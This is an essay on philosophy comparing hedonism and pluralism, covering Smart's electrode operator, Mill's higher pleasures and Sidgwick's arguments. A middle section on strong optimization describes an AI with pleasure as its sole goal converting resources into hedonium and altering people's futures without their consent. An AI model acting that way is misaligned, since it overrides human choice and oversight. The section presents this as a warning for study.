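# Hedonism and Pluralism: Agreement in Ordinary Life, Divergence Under Strong Optimization

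## Hedonism, pluralism and the case that divides them

In philosophy, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Pluralism is the view that at least two kinds of thing are good in themselves, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge. "Pleasure" is meant broadly here, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* it includes contentment, relief, joy and tranquillity as well as bodily pleasures. A hedonist doesn't have to be selfish, since the view can apply to everyone's pleasure equally.

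Hedonists and pluralists disagree about what ultimately matters, but in ordinary life they recommend nearly the same things. Friendship, knowledge and freedom are dependable sources of pleasure, so hedonists have good reason to protect them. Pluralists share that reason and also value these things for their own sake. The agreement depends on pleasure normally coming from such sources. If someone could produce pleasure directly, hedonists would lose much of their reason to protect friendship, knowledge and freedom, but pluralists would still have reason to do so.

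Final value is the value a thing has in itself, and instrumental value is the value it has because of what it leads to. Money has only instrumental value. Some things have both, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself but useful if it teaches you to keep away from the dog. Many philosophers write "intrinsic" instead of "final". Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this confuses two different contrasts, intrinsic against extrinsic and final against instrumental. The dispute between hedonists and pluralists concerns the second contrast, between ends and means.

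A hedonist can admit that many different experiences are good in themselves, from drinking a coffee to finishing a logic proof. According to Chris Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, hedonists and pluralists disagree about why things are good. For the hedonist, each of these experiences is good because it is pleasant. A pluralist gives more than one explanation, for example that pleasures are good because they are pleasant and that knowledge is good simply because it is knowledge.

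Heathwood also separates what is good for a person from what makes a state of the world good. Someone can be a hedonist about the first and a pluralist about the second, by holding that only pleasure benefits anybody and that a world is better when people share the pleasure equally. Pluralists' lists differ depending on which of the two they describe. James Griffin's list of what makes a life go well has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. W. D. Ross, writing about the goodness of the world, included pleasure going to the virtuous and pain to the vicious, even though the pain doesn't benefit the vicious.

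| | How a hedonist explains its value | How a pluralist explains its value |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Friends enjoy each other's company and spare each other pain | All of that, and friendship is also good in itself |
| Knowledge | Learning is often pleasant, and discoveries make other lives pleasanter | All of that, and understanding is also good in itself |
| Freedom | People usually know best what they will enjoy, and they resent coercion | All of that, and running one's own life is also good in itself |

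### Poetry, pushpin and fecundity

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart set out both the agreement and its limit in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), which he wrote with his critic Bernard Williams. As an act-utilitarian, Smart judged an action right or wrong by the total goodness or badness of its consequences. A utilitarian therefore needs a view about which consequences are good, and Smart distinguished three. Jeremy Bentham looked only at pleasure and pain. G. E. Moore, whom Smart called an "ideal" utilitarian, thought that some states of mind, such as acquiring knowledge, have value independently of their pleasantness. John Stuart Mill, whom Smart called a "quasi-ideal" utilitarian, took a position in between by distinguishing higher and lower pleasures.

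Smart illustrated the difference with algebra, though he warned that the analogy was very rough. If *x* is the pleasantness of an experience and *y* and *z* are its other qualities, Bentham would value the experience at *x* alone. Mill would value it at *x* × *y* × *z*, which is zero whenever *x* is zero. Moore would value it at something more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, so an experience with no pleasure in it can still have the value *y* × *z*. Moore is plainly a pluralist, but philosophers dispute whether Mill is one.

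Bentham said that pushpin, a children's game played with pins, is as good as poetry if both give the same quantity of pleasure. Smart defends this view against the charge of philistinism by arguing that the quantities are rarely equal once we count later effects. Poetry has far more of what Bentham called *fecundity*, the tendency of a pleasure to lead to further pleasures. The pushpin player will probably get bored, while the reader of poetry is likely to stay interested for life. Reading poetry may also develop the reader's imagination and sensitivity, making them better able to contribute to other people's happiness.

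The benefits to others can outweigh even a loss to oneself. Smart imagines two brothers, one docile and supremely contented, the other ambitious and perhaps rather unhappy. If the ambitious brother discovers a remedy for a disease or an improvement in agriculture, countless easygoing people can lead contented lives that poverty or illness would otherwise have ruined. A pure hedonist can therefore prefer the discontented brother. The coarser pleasures also often reduce later enjoyment. Too much food leaves a person fat and without zest, and a connoisseur of whisky may enjoy himself just as much as a connoisseur of poetry but risks a headache in the morning.

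A hedonist compares activities by *p* + *f*, where *p* is the pleasure of an activity while it lasts and *f* is all the pleasure it leads to later, in oneself and in others. Poetry and pushpin may have the same *p*, but poetry has the higher *f*, so the hedonist already prefers it. The quasi-ideal utilitarian gives poetry extra credit for its quality, which doesn't change the ranking. Smart therefore concludes that the two will recommend the same things in most circumstances of ordinary life. He also expects little practical disagreement with Moore, even though they hold different views about an imaginary deluded sadist who delights in torments that nobody is suffering.

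This treatment does not resolve one case. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, perhaps we should shrink the human population and keep many millions of sheep instead, and the same argument might extend to fish or beetles. Smart found this hard to accept, and suspected that his readers shared his preference for complex and intellectual pleasures even apart from their effects. He set the case aside in practice because anyone who favoured such a replacement would have no chance of getting others to adopt it. That reason depends on who holds power and what they will accept, not on the fecundity of complex pleasures.

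### The electrode operator

Smart's exception to the agreement starts from experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever, sometimes for hours, to stimulate their own brains. He imagines a bald man doing the same with electrodes sticking out of his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating and one for drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends much of the rest at a switch. Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should culminate in this, and his first reaction is "Surely not." He adds that one wants to say men were made for higher things, even though one knows that natural selection produced them and that they were not made for anything.

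A hedonist could reply that such pleasure is infecund, and Smart answers this reply in steps. Overindulgence in ordinary sex may weaken the body or interfere with romantic love, but the current would bypass the usual biochemistry and cause no excessive secretion of hormones. Operators might still enjoy themselves so much that they neglected everything else and the human race died out. Smart therefore supposes that a man does his full share of work, comes home to a few hours at the electrodes, and suffers no ill effects. The pleasure is then so great and so easy to repeat that its lack of fecundity does not matter. In the sum above, *f* is zero, but *p* alone exceeds poetry's *p* and *f* combined.

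Smart then extends the case to a whole society. Medicine, engineering and agriculture have become so good that most people can spend most of their time operating electrodes without hunger, disease or squalor resulting. Smart asks whether this is the millennium we have been striving for, and answers, "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

Smart has no doubt that the operator is contented and enjoying himself. He thinks the hesitation to call the operator happy comes from the difference between being contented in a certain state and being contented now at the prospect of it. A person can have either kind of contentment without the other. Smart once bought a ticket for a cable car knowing that halfway up the mountain he would wish he had not, yet he would have been annoyed if the ticket office had refused him. The electrode case is the reverse. Someone who wants to write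 a book or get into a cricket team would be dismayed to hear that he must become an operator tomorrow, even if he knew that he would then be perfectly satisfied.

On this analysis, calling another person happy partly expresses approval. I must be contented at the prospect of his being in his present state of mind, and at the prospect of being in such a state myself. "Happy" is still mainly a descriptive word. It would be absurd to call someone happy who was always intensely dissatisfied, and the word describes a stretch of life rather than a moment, just as "wet" describes a climate over time rather than a single shower. But once a life meets the minimum of contentment and enjoyment, people judge how happy it is by what they favour. The maxim "You ought to maximize happiness" therefore contains an evaluation in "happiness" as well as in "ought", and two utilitarians can both accept it while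 wanting different futures.

This is a good explanation of why people balk at the word. It doesn't settle the case of the electrode society, because a hedonist can talk about enjoyment instead of happiness, and Smart has already granted that the operator enjoys himself. A pure hedonist has to defend the higher pleasures by their fecundity, their tendency to produce further pleasures, and Smart concedes that this defence might fail in "a world made safe for electrode operators". He says that two utilitarians might then advocate very different courses of action, and that the difference between them would be simply an ultimate difference in attitude. This reflects his wider view that basic moral principles express attitudes rather than report facts. A philosopher who believes in moral facts will think that one of the two is mistaken.

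On pages 66–67 of the book, Smart adds further possibilities of what he calls the "science fiction" type. Suppose that selective breeding could markedly raise the intelligence of the whole human race without tyranny or loss of genetic diversity. An ideal utilitarian may want this because more intelligent states of mind are better in themselves. A hedonist will want it only if it increases pleasure, for instance because stupidity is a main cause of war and poverty, or because intelligent people have more ways to enjoy themselves. Smart then imagines a "superman", which could be a higher species or a conscious, ultra-intelligent artefact. He asks whether those who rank Socrates above the satisfied fool should give the superman precedence over themselves, but leaves the question open. Citing the statistician I. J. Good, he also mentions a machine cleverer than any human that designs a still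 cleverer machine. In developing the example, however, he considers such an artefact only as a being whose happiness might count, not as an agent that might set about making everyone else happy.

### Strong optimization and hedonium

Current introductions to utilitarianism still say that the main theories of wellbeing overlap in practice. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches effective ways to raise wellbeing, makes the typical claim that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. The institute treats the extent of the overlap as an empirical question about which much is still unknown. It cites a modest gap between hedonism and a theory based on people's desires about their lives as a whole. High income does more for people's satisfaction with their lives than for their mood from moment to moment.

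This kind of evidence comes from ordinary lives. People and governments choose among a few options, nearly all of which include friends, schools and some freedom of movement, so a hedonist who picks the most pleasant option gets those as well. *Strong optimization* is a search through a very wide range of possible worlds for the one that scores highest on a stated goal, combined with the power to bring that world about. With so many options, the most pleasant one may include no friends, schools or freedom of movement.

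Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation* (2016), a page on the design of safe AI, gives a general reason to expect this. The highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme edge of the range of solutions. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. An agent that makes as many smiling faces as possible will make each one tiny, and one that maximizes human safety will drive human freedom to zero. An agent that maximizes only pleasure leaves friendship, knowledge and freedom unconstrained. It might behave normally while it had few options, and stop doing so only when it found better ones.

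Yudkowsky means this as a warning about goals that omit something we care about. He grants that if the right values were extremely simple, someone could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would then be exactly what we wanted. Hedonists can say their values meet this condition, since they recognize only one final good. The result would look weird, but they don't take that as a sign that anything has gone wrong.

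The result is usually called *hedonium*, meaning matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the resources used. Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), along with "dolorium" for matter optimized for pain. He points out that the Sun puts out many times more energy than goes into life on Earth, and that animal nervous systems use only part of what life uses. He concludes that if a civilization spread across the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, all human and animal life would be negligible in a hedonistic utilitarian's total.

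In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might produce pleasure. The AI would run digital minds in euphoria and, to save resources, leave out whatever pleasure does not require, possibly including memory, perception and language. Smart's operator, by contrast, still goes to work. Whether Bostrom's stripped-down minds would feel anything is uncertain, and the AI would rely on its own definition of pleasure to decide what it could safely omit.

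Smart could treat the breakdown of agreement as remote because the technology did not exist and, as with the sheep, the public would not have accepted it. A very capable AI might remove both obstacles by inventing the technology and using it without needing anyone's consent. Yudkowsky, a pluralist, makes this connection in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He counts art, science, love, freedom and friendship among his final values, and regards the matter as an important ethical issue when agents are powerful enough to alter people's futures without their knowledge. The problem could arise even if the AI were not hedonist. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds may come to derive far more benefit than humans from each unit of resources, which would create a difficulty for any view that gives weight to where benefits are greatest.

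Whether the theories diverge in these cases and how far they diverge are separate questions. Whether they diverge depends on whether pleasure can exist without the rest of a life, and what resources that takes. How far they diverge depends on both the technology and the weight the pluralist gives each good. A pluralist who values pleasure highly among other goods might welcome evenings of electrode stimulation, or hedonium around distant and otherwise lifeless stars, and object only when these began to displace everything else.

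Philosophers disagree about whether the divergence is evidence for either theory. Good thought the possibility of electrode pleasure reduced hedonism to absurdity, while Smart, working from the same experiments, found a difference in attitude. Hedonists can also say that people mistake very reliable means to pleasure for ends in themselves. Heathwood cites Smart for this explanation but cautions that such arguments risk debunking every intuition about value, including the intuition that pleasure is good.

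## Mill and Sidgwick on ordinary goods as means to happiness

The idea that people come to treat reliable means to pleasure as ends is much older than Smart. Mill made it central to his defence of hedonism in *Utilitarianism* (1863), though he didn't think that treating them as ends was a mistake. He thought that people want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sakes, that life would be much poorer if they didn't, and that a hedonist can accept all of this.

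### How a means becomes part of the end

Mill needs this idea because of how he argues for hedonism in chapter 4 of the book. He says that nobody can strictly prove that something is good as an end, and that the only evidence we can offer is that people desire it. People desire happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, so happiness is one end. To show that it is the only one, he also has to show that people never desire anything else as an end. But some people seem to desire virtue as genuinely as they desire pleasure, and Mill's opponents concluded that virtue is a second end.

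Mill agrees with his opponents that people want virtue for itself, and he goes further. A person's mind is not in the right state, he says, unless they love virtue for itself, even when it fails to produce its usual benefits. He thinks this is consistent with hedonism because happiness has many ingredients. For someone who loves music, enjoying it is part of being happy, not a means to some further thing called happiness. Virtue can also become part of a person's happiness, although it doesn't start that way.

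Money is Mill's clearest example of the process. It is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its worth lies in what it can buy. But people associate money so often with getting other things that they start to take pleasure in simply having it. Their desire to possess it may become stronger than their desire to use it, and may keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Power and fame become ends in a similar way. Each seems to give some immediate pleasure, but Mill thinks they attract people mainly because they help so much in getting everything else.

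Mill welcomes this feature of human nature because he thinks the pleasures of satisfying our "primitive desires" don't fill much of a life. The acquired pleasures last longer, cover more of it and can even be more intense. He treats virtue differently from money, power and fame. The love of those three can make someone harmful to other people, so a utilitarian should approve of it only until it does. Mill wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible, because nothing else makes them so valuable to others.

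His argument that happiness is the only final good has four steps:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable as an end is that people desire it as an end.
2. When people desire something as an end, they do so because they find it pleasant or find its absence painful.
3. Anything they desire in this way is part of their happiness.
4. So people desire nothing as an end except happiness, and we have no evidence that anything else is desirable as an end.

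The argument depends mostly on step 2. Mill says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and he asks readers to confirm this by observing themselves and others. He expects them to object that a person of firm character may do the right thing without any thought of pleasure, even at great personal sacrifice. Mill accepts this but attributes it to will rather than desire. The will to do right begins in desire and later continues by habit. Mill values this habit because other people can rely on it, but he says it is a means to good and not a good in itself.

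### A source of pleasure or a second final good

Mill's phrase "part of happiness" could mean that virtue is a source of pleasure that people have come to love. It could also mean that virtue is good in itself alongside pleasure, which would make Mill a pluralist. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought the phrase hid a contradiction. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so if money is part of happiness, Moore argued, the actual coins must be part of somebody's pleasant feelings. He called this "contemptible nonsense" and accused Mill of breaking down the distinction between means and ends, on which hedonism depends.

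Roger Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, looks for a reading that escapes this objection. He concludes that Mill reaches his conclusion only if what people want is the enjoyable experience of being virtuous. On this reading "music" is short for the pleasure of music and "virtue" for the pleasure of virtue, and Mill was speaking loosely when he said that people desire virtue for itself. Crisp rejects two other readings. The first is that possessing money and acting virtuously are themselves pleasant experiences, but Mill allows that acting virtuously can be more painful than pleasant. The second is that Mill only means to explain how the desire for virtue arose, through an association between virtue and pleasure. That explanation may be true, but it doesn't help Mill, because a desire for virtue is still a desire for something other than pleasure, however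 it arose.

John Skorupski, in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2005), takes Mill's words more literally. A generous person who gives a present takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, not in the prospect of getting pleasure. They desire the giving itself, because they think of it as enjoyable. This reading is closer to how generous people describe themselves, but it weakens the argument, since a person who wants to give wants something that isn't a pleasant feeling.

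The two readings disagree about what people want, but on both, virtue depends on pleasure for its value. Mill says that if virtue gave a person no pleasure, and its absence no pain, that person would not love or desire it, except for other benefits to themselves or to people they cared for. He concludes that nothing is good for human beings unless it is pleasant or a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. A pluralist would say that virtue keeps some value even when it gives nobody pleasure. For Mill, "part of happiness" therefore means a source of pleasure that people love without calculating, not a second final good.

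On Crisp's reading, what matters is the enjoyable experience of being virtuous, which a person might have without the virtue. Crisp imagines Ahmed, who spends his days on intellectual and moral pursuits and enjoys them, and Bina, who lies in a coma and dreams roughly the same experiences. If only the feel of the experiences counts, the two lives are equally good. Mill could insist that only genuine experiences count, but then he couldn't say that being genuine adds to their value, because a hedonist thinks only enjoyment does that. He might also say that genuine pleasures are of a higher quality, an answer that depends on his ranking of pleasures.

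Crisp thinks that Mill's proof fails. He adapts a case from Derek Parfit in which a mother must choose between two futures. In one, her children succeed but she is distressed because she believes they have failed. In the other, they fail but she is pleased because she believes they have succeeded. She may well choose their success, and if she does, she wants as an end something that will bring her no pleasure. Mill might reply that the thought of their success pleases her while she is choosing. This would explain her choice, but it wouldn't make her children's success an experience of hers.

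### Mill's crisis and the paradox of hedonism

Mill had seen in his own life how an acquired pleasure can fail. In his *Autobiography* he describes how he grew up aiming to reform the world and identified his own happiness entirely with that aim. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for could happen immediately, and realized he would not. For months afterwards he took no delight in virtue, the general good, or anything else.

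Mill blamed the way his teachers had formed his pleasures. They had used praise and blame, reward and punishment, to attach pleasure to whatever benefits humanity. Such links are artificial, and he thought that a habit of analysis wears them away, because analysis separates ideas that have only happened to occur together. It strengthens our grasp of real causes and effects but weakens associations that are "a mere matter of feeling". On the theory he then held, every pleasure except the purely physical ones came from association, so analysis threatened nearly all of them. He knew that sympathy with others was the surest source of happiness but, as he puts it, knowing that a feeling would make him happy did not give him the feeling.

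This complicates the optimistic account in *Utilitarianism*. If virtue becomes part of a person's happiness through association, it can also stop being part of it, and the person may be unable to restore the link by choice. Mill began to recover when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears, and he later found lasting help in Wordsworth's poetry. He still believed that happiness was the test of all rules of conduct and the end of life. But he now thought that people reach it only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others, the improvement of mankind, or an art that they follow "as itself an ideal end", and that they stop being happy when they ask themselves whether they are.

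Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the claim that some of what people do for pleasure gets them less of it than they would otherwise have had. Hedonism can be true even if this happens often, because it is a claim about what is good, not about how to get pleasure. But the paradox gives a hedonist a strong reason to live much as a pluralist does, caring about friends and discoveries for their own sakes and not checking how much pleasure each one brings.

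That reason has limits. Mill offers his advice as the best for people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, which he thinks includes the great majority. The advice is also limited to people who pursue their own happiness by ordinary means. Smart's electrode operator aims directly at pleasure and gets it every time he presses the switch, because the current does not depend on his attention.

Mill also worried that if reformers succeeded and everyone became free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life might cease to be pleasures, because struggle and privation would no longer keep them up. Wordsworth reassured him by showing him pleasures of feeling and contemplation that had no connection with struggle and that everyone could share. Mill's answer to a world without hardship was therefore a better source of pleasure, in nature and poetry, and he didn't consider a world where people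 could have the pleasure without any such source.

### Sidgwick on truth, freedom and virtue

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick defends hedonism without Mill's theory of desire. He accepts that people want many things besides pleasure. In a passage that Crisp quotes, he observes that even hunger differs from looking forward to the pleasure of eating. He asks which of these wants people can justify on reflection.

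Sidgwick first argues that virtue cannot be the only final good. Wisdom is insight into what is good, benevolence is doing good to others, and justice is distributing good impartially. It would be absurd to say that the good in these definitions consists of the same insight, benevolence and distribution. Robert Shaver, in *Sidgwick on Virtue* (2008), points out that this refutes only the view that nothing except virtue is good. Most of Sidgwick's opponents thought that virtue was one good among several.

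Sidgwick states their view carefully in his chapter on ultimate good. Suppose a man prefers knowing the truth to relying on comfortable fictions, even though he expects the truth to be more painful and to have no later benefits. Sidgwick holds that this man wants a relation between his mind and something outside it, not a better state of consciousness. If he later learns that what he took for truth was false, he will think his preference was mistaken. He would have no reason to think so if he had been choosing between two passing experiences, because no later discovery could change how they felt.

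Freedom is a similar case. Someone may choose to be free and poor rather than live in luxurious servitude, even if the comforts would bring more pleasure than the feeling of being free. They are averse to having their will subject to someone else's, and would think their choice mistaken if they came to believe that everyone is a slave of circumstances anyway. People who give up pleasure for virtue or beauty likewise believe that their ideal is valid for all minds. Sidgwick calls such connections between a person and the world "objective relations". A pluralist can say that they are part of a good conscious life, and that benevolence should therefore promote them as well as happiness.

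### Two arguments for hedonism

Sidgwick gives two arguments against this proposal. The first appeals to the reader's own judgement after reflection. It seems clear to Sidgwick that knowledge, virtue or freedom, considered apart from the consciousness that accompanies or results from it, is no more desirable in itself than a material object that nobody ever experiences. He admits that people do have preferences for such things. But he thinks that when they "sit down in a cool hour", in Joseph Butler's phrase, they can justify the importance of these things only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings.

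Shaver questions the comparison with material objects. An unseen object adds nothing because it has no connection with anybody's mind, but a pluralist can say that a belief and its truth together form a whole worth more than the belief alone. The pluralist never claimed that a belief's truth changes how the believer feels, so it is no objection that it doesn't. The argument offers little else to a reader who doesn't share Sidgwick's reaction.

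Sidgwick's second argument is meant to rely less on private reaction. He compares the ordinary judgements of mankind and claims that common sense commends these goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He thinks beauty is an obvious case. He also thinks it would be paradoxical to keep calling any degree of freedom, or any other form of social order, desirable if we were certain that it did not tend to promote the general happiness.

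Sidgwick spends longer on knowledge, because people admire some science that has no apparent use. He gives several reasons why a hedonist should admire it too. Knowledge that has long been fruitless may unexpectedly become fruitful, and one field may throw light on a distant one. Even a branch of science that never became useful would give the inquirer the "refined and innocent pleasures of curiosity" and exercise habits of mind likely to produce useful knowledge elsewhere. He adds that when a subject has almost no use, people start to complain that the effort is misdirected. And when people seriously dispute whether a kind of research is legitimate, as they had recently done over experiments on live animals, both sides usually argue about benefits and suffering.

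Virtue is harder to test because so much moral talk encourages it that even asking whether there can be too much sounds odd. Sidgwick points to rare cases of moral fanaticism, in which people focus so much on cultivating virtue that they neglect other conditions of happiness. He thinks most of us would agree that in such cases the general happiness should determine how far to cultivate virtue.

The proportion holds only if we count all the consequences of each good. Moore doubted even this version, and he adds that it would certainly be false to say that people commend each state of mind in proportion to its own pleasantness. Sidgwick's claim, like Smart's defence of poetry, depends on later pleasures as well as immediate ones.

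As Shaver explains, even a perfect match between praise and pleasure would not show that knowledge is only a means to happiness. Suppose every piece of knowledge has the same final value, *k*, in addition to the happiness it produces, *h*. If three discoveries have *h* of 1, 10 and 100, a hedonist would value them at those amounts. If *k* is 5, a pluralist would value them at 6, 15 and 105, and rank them in the same order. The two rankings would differ only if some less useful knowledge had enough extra final value to overtake more useful knowledge. Sidgwick's claim about proportion is too rough to rule out small differences of that kind.

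Fruitless science is therefore his most useful example, because *h* is close to zero and any *k* should be easier to see. If people complain that such research wastes effort, they probably think *k* is small. But they may only mean that the same effort could have produced something better. The example of the fanatic has a similar weakness. It suggests that happiness matters more than virtue in that case, but a pluralist can accept this and still hold that virtue has some value of its own.

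Sidgwick concedes that the second argument "obviously cannot be made completely cogent", because several cultivated people judge knowledge, art and virtue to be ends apart from the pleasure they give. He also argues that pluralists lack a common standard for weighing these goods against one another and against happiness.

### Why common sense resists hedonism

If common sense really follows pleasure so closely, it is odd that most people dislike the conclusion that pleasure is the only final good. Sidgwick admits the dislike and offers four explanations of it:

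1. The word "pleasure" suggests the coarser and commoner kinds of enjoyment, while Sidgwick uses it for every feeling that is desirable as a feeling. It also reminds people of pleasures that lead to greater pain or to the loss of more important pleasures. Bentham called these "impure", and we shrink from including them in our idea of the good even hypothetically.
2. People can feel many important pleasures only if they want something other than pleasure. Someone who helps others merely in order to enjoy helping will miss the enjoyment that comes from real concern. So even a person who thinks pleasure is the only final good should not always aim at it.
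3. When people hear that happiness is the sole good, they imagine everyone pursuing their own happiness and neglecting other people's. They rightly object to this selfish version. One person's happiness is also a narrow, brief and insecure thing to devote a life to, whereas the happiness of all present and future sentient beings is an aim vast enough to satisfy the imagination.
4. Even the happiness of everyone is easier to achieve when people don't aim at it all the time. They act more effectively when they concentrate on limited goals, and a full and happy life seems to require interests other than anybody's happiness.

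Sidgwick concludes from the last point that it is rational to pursue virtue, truth, freedom and beauty for their own sakes, although only "indirectly and secondarily". The aim of doing so is still happiness, which comes partly from enjoying the pursuit itself. A scientist should care about the truth without constantly asking how much pleasure each experiment will cause. But when people decide how much of their lives to give to science, or whether to support it over art, Sidgwick thinks they should compare how much happiness each produces.

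These explanations would give people a reason to resist hedonism even if it were true. They also imply that the resistance should weaken when its causes are removed. Misunderstandings about coarse pleasures and selfishness should disappear once a hedonist explains the view, and the need to aim at other things should disappear if somebody finds a way to have the pleasure without the aim. But a person who understands the theory and imagines such a method may still think it would be bad to lose knowledge and freedom. Sidgwick hasn't explained that person's resistance, unless old habits of judgement persist after they stop being useful.

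### If the link to pleasure were cut

Two changes could weaken the hedonist's case for these goods. People might stop enjoying knowledge or freedom, as Mill stopped enjoying the prospect of reform. Or they might enjoy them as much as ever, but another source might provide far more pleasure for the same time and resources. On Sidgwick's account, we have no reason to pursue a good that neither gives pleasure nor leads to it. If a better source of pleasure appears, we still have reason to pursue the older goods for the pleasure they produce, but not where they compete with the new source. The advice to pursue truth for its own sake would also lose its justification, since Sidgwick gives it because the pursuit makes people happier.

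Mill's account has nearly the same implication, with a difference for people who already love virtue. They would feel pain without it, and a hedonist has to count that pain. But Mill says that virtue is not "naturally and originally" part of the end. People who never came to associate virtue with pleasure would miss nothing, so long as they had as much happiness from other sources and did not harm others. Mill could reply that the replacement pleasures were of lower quality, but his account of means and parts gives him no other reason to object.

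Sidgwick accepted the implication for virtue in an 1889 article in *Mind*, which Shaver quotes. He imagines virtue and happiness as alternatives "from a universal point of view" and says he has no doubt that he prefers happiness. He would not think it right to make other people more moral if he clearly foresaw that they would become less happy, and he says he would make a similar choice about his own future virtue. Hastings Rashdall, a utilitarian who counted virtue as a good in itself, found this hard to believe and asked readers whether it correctly represented their own moral consciousness, or Sidgwick's.

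*The Methods of Ethics* makes it hard for Sidgwick to reject the wider case, although he was not discussing electrodes or anything like them. He thinks each person is the final judge, while having a feeling, of how desirable it is merely as a feeling. Smart's operator is contented and suffers no ill effects, so Sidgwick could not call his pleasure impure unless it displaced more important pleasures. He would probably have accepted that knowledge and freedom should be given up too, while doubting that human beings could be so happy without them.

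Accepting this would have left Sidgwick with less support for hedonism. His second argument relies on the claim that common sense praises things in proportion to the pleasure they produce, and he drew his examples from a world in which knowledge and freedom usually produce a lot of pleasure. If most people still valued knowledge and freedom after the pleasure had gone, their praise would no longer be proportional to pleasure. Sidgwick would then have to rely on his own judgement on calm reflection and his complaint that pluralists have no common standard.

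## Mill's higher pleasures and whether they turn hedonism into pluralism

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill defends what is now called qualitative hedonism, the view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so a small amount of one kind can be worth more than a large amount of another. If this view works, a hedonist can refuse to trade knowledge and friendship for a stronger source of pleasure, such as the electrode operator's, without admitting that anything except pleasure is good in itself. Sidgwick gave up this defense, and many of Mill's critics replied that anyone who ranks pleasures by quality is already a pluralist.

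### The competent judges

Mill was answering critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had replied that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill agrees, but he calls these "circumstantial advantages" and wants to show that mental pleasures are also better in themselves. Smart's appeal to the fecundity of poetry is a defence of the older kind, which is why the electrode example could defeat it.

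Mill compares two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both and are equally able to enjoy them. If all or almost all of these judges prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is more desirable. Mill says it is superior in quality if they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature is capable of. Crisp, in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, adds that the judges must enjoy each pleasure properly. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds them of a beautiful lecturer can't judge the pleasures of philosophy.

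Mill is confident that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if they believed the fool was more satisfied. He attributes this mainly to a sense of dignity. He also distinguishes happiness from contentment. A being with few capacities is easy to satisfy, while a more gifted one will always find its happiness imperfect, but Mill still thinks it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He argues that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

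People still often choose the lower pleasure. Mill says some give in to temptation, just as people ruin their health for a bodily pleasure while knowing that health matters more. Others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compares to a tender plant, because their work and company gave them no chance to use it. These explanations are plausible, but they make the test hard to fail. If someone tried the electrodes for a year and then preferred them to philosophy, Mill could call that person weak or no longer competent to judge. He would need evidence of the weakness or incapacity other than the choice itself.

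Crisp treats the judges' preference as fallible evidence that a pleasure is better, not as what makes it better. Mill points out that we rely on the same kind of evidence about quantity, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper. The philosopher Alan Ryan objected that a philosopher who is a half-hearted sensualist can't estimate the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist flicking through Hume can estimate those of philosophy. Crisp replies that many of the philosophers he knows enjoy both kinds of pleasure.

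Elizabeth Anderson has a more damaging objection, which David Sobel quotes in *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002). She would not give up the pleasures of reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or the pleasures of chocolate for any amount of fiction. Refusing to trade one pleasure for another therefore shows that they differ, but not that one ranks above the other.

Mill's examples also involve more than pleasure. A person who refuses to become a fool may want to keep their knowledge and the people they love, as well as the enjoyment these bring. Pluralists would expect the same refusal. Mill's judges can speak only about amounts of pleasure that their own nature allows, so their refusal is weak evidence about a redesigned mind that could feel far more.

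### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp tests Mill's view with a story. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at seventy-seven. Or you can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild sensual pleasure, rather like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel will make the oyster's life as long as you like.

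On Bentham's view, you should choose the oyster's life if the angel offers enough time. Suppose a year as Haydn contains 1,000 units of pleasure and a year as the oyster contains 1. Haydn's 77 years contain 77,000 units, so the oyster's life contains more pleasure if it lasts longer than 77,000 years. The oyster doesn't get bored, so its pleasure per year doesn't fall over time.

Mill might mean that higher pleasures count for more. If their quality multiplies the value of Haydn's pleasures by another 1,000, the oyster still overtakes him after 77 million years. Or Mill might mean that higher pleasures *trump* lower ones, so that no amount of the lower can equal some finite amount of the higher. Haydn's pleasure in conducting a single symphony could then be worth more than any length of life as the oyster. Crisp points out that Mill runs the two ideas together, and that only trumping guarantees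 that Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives.

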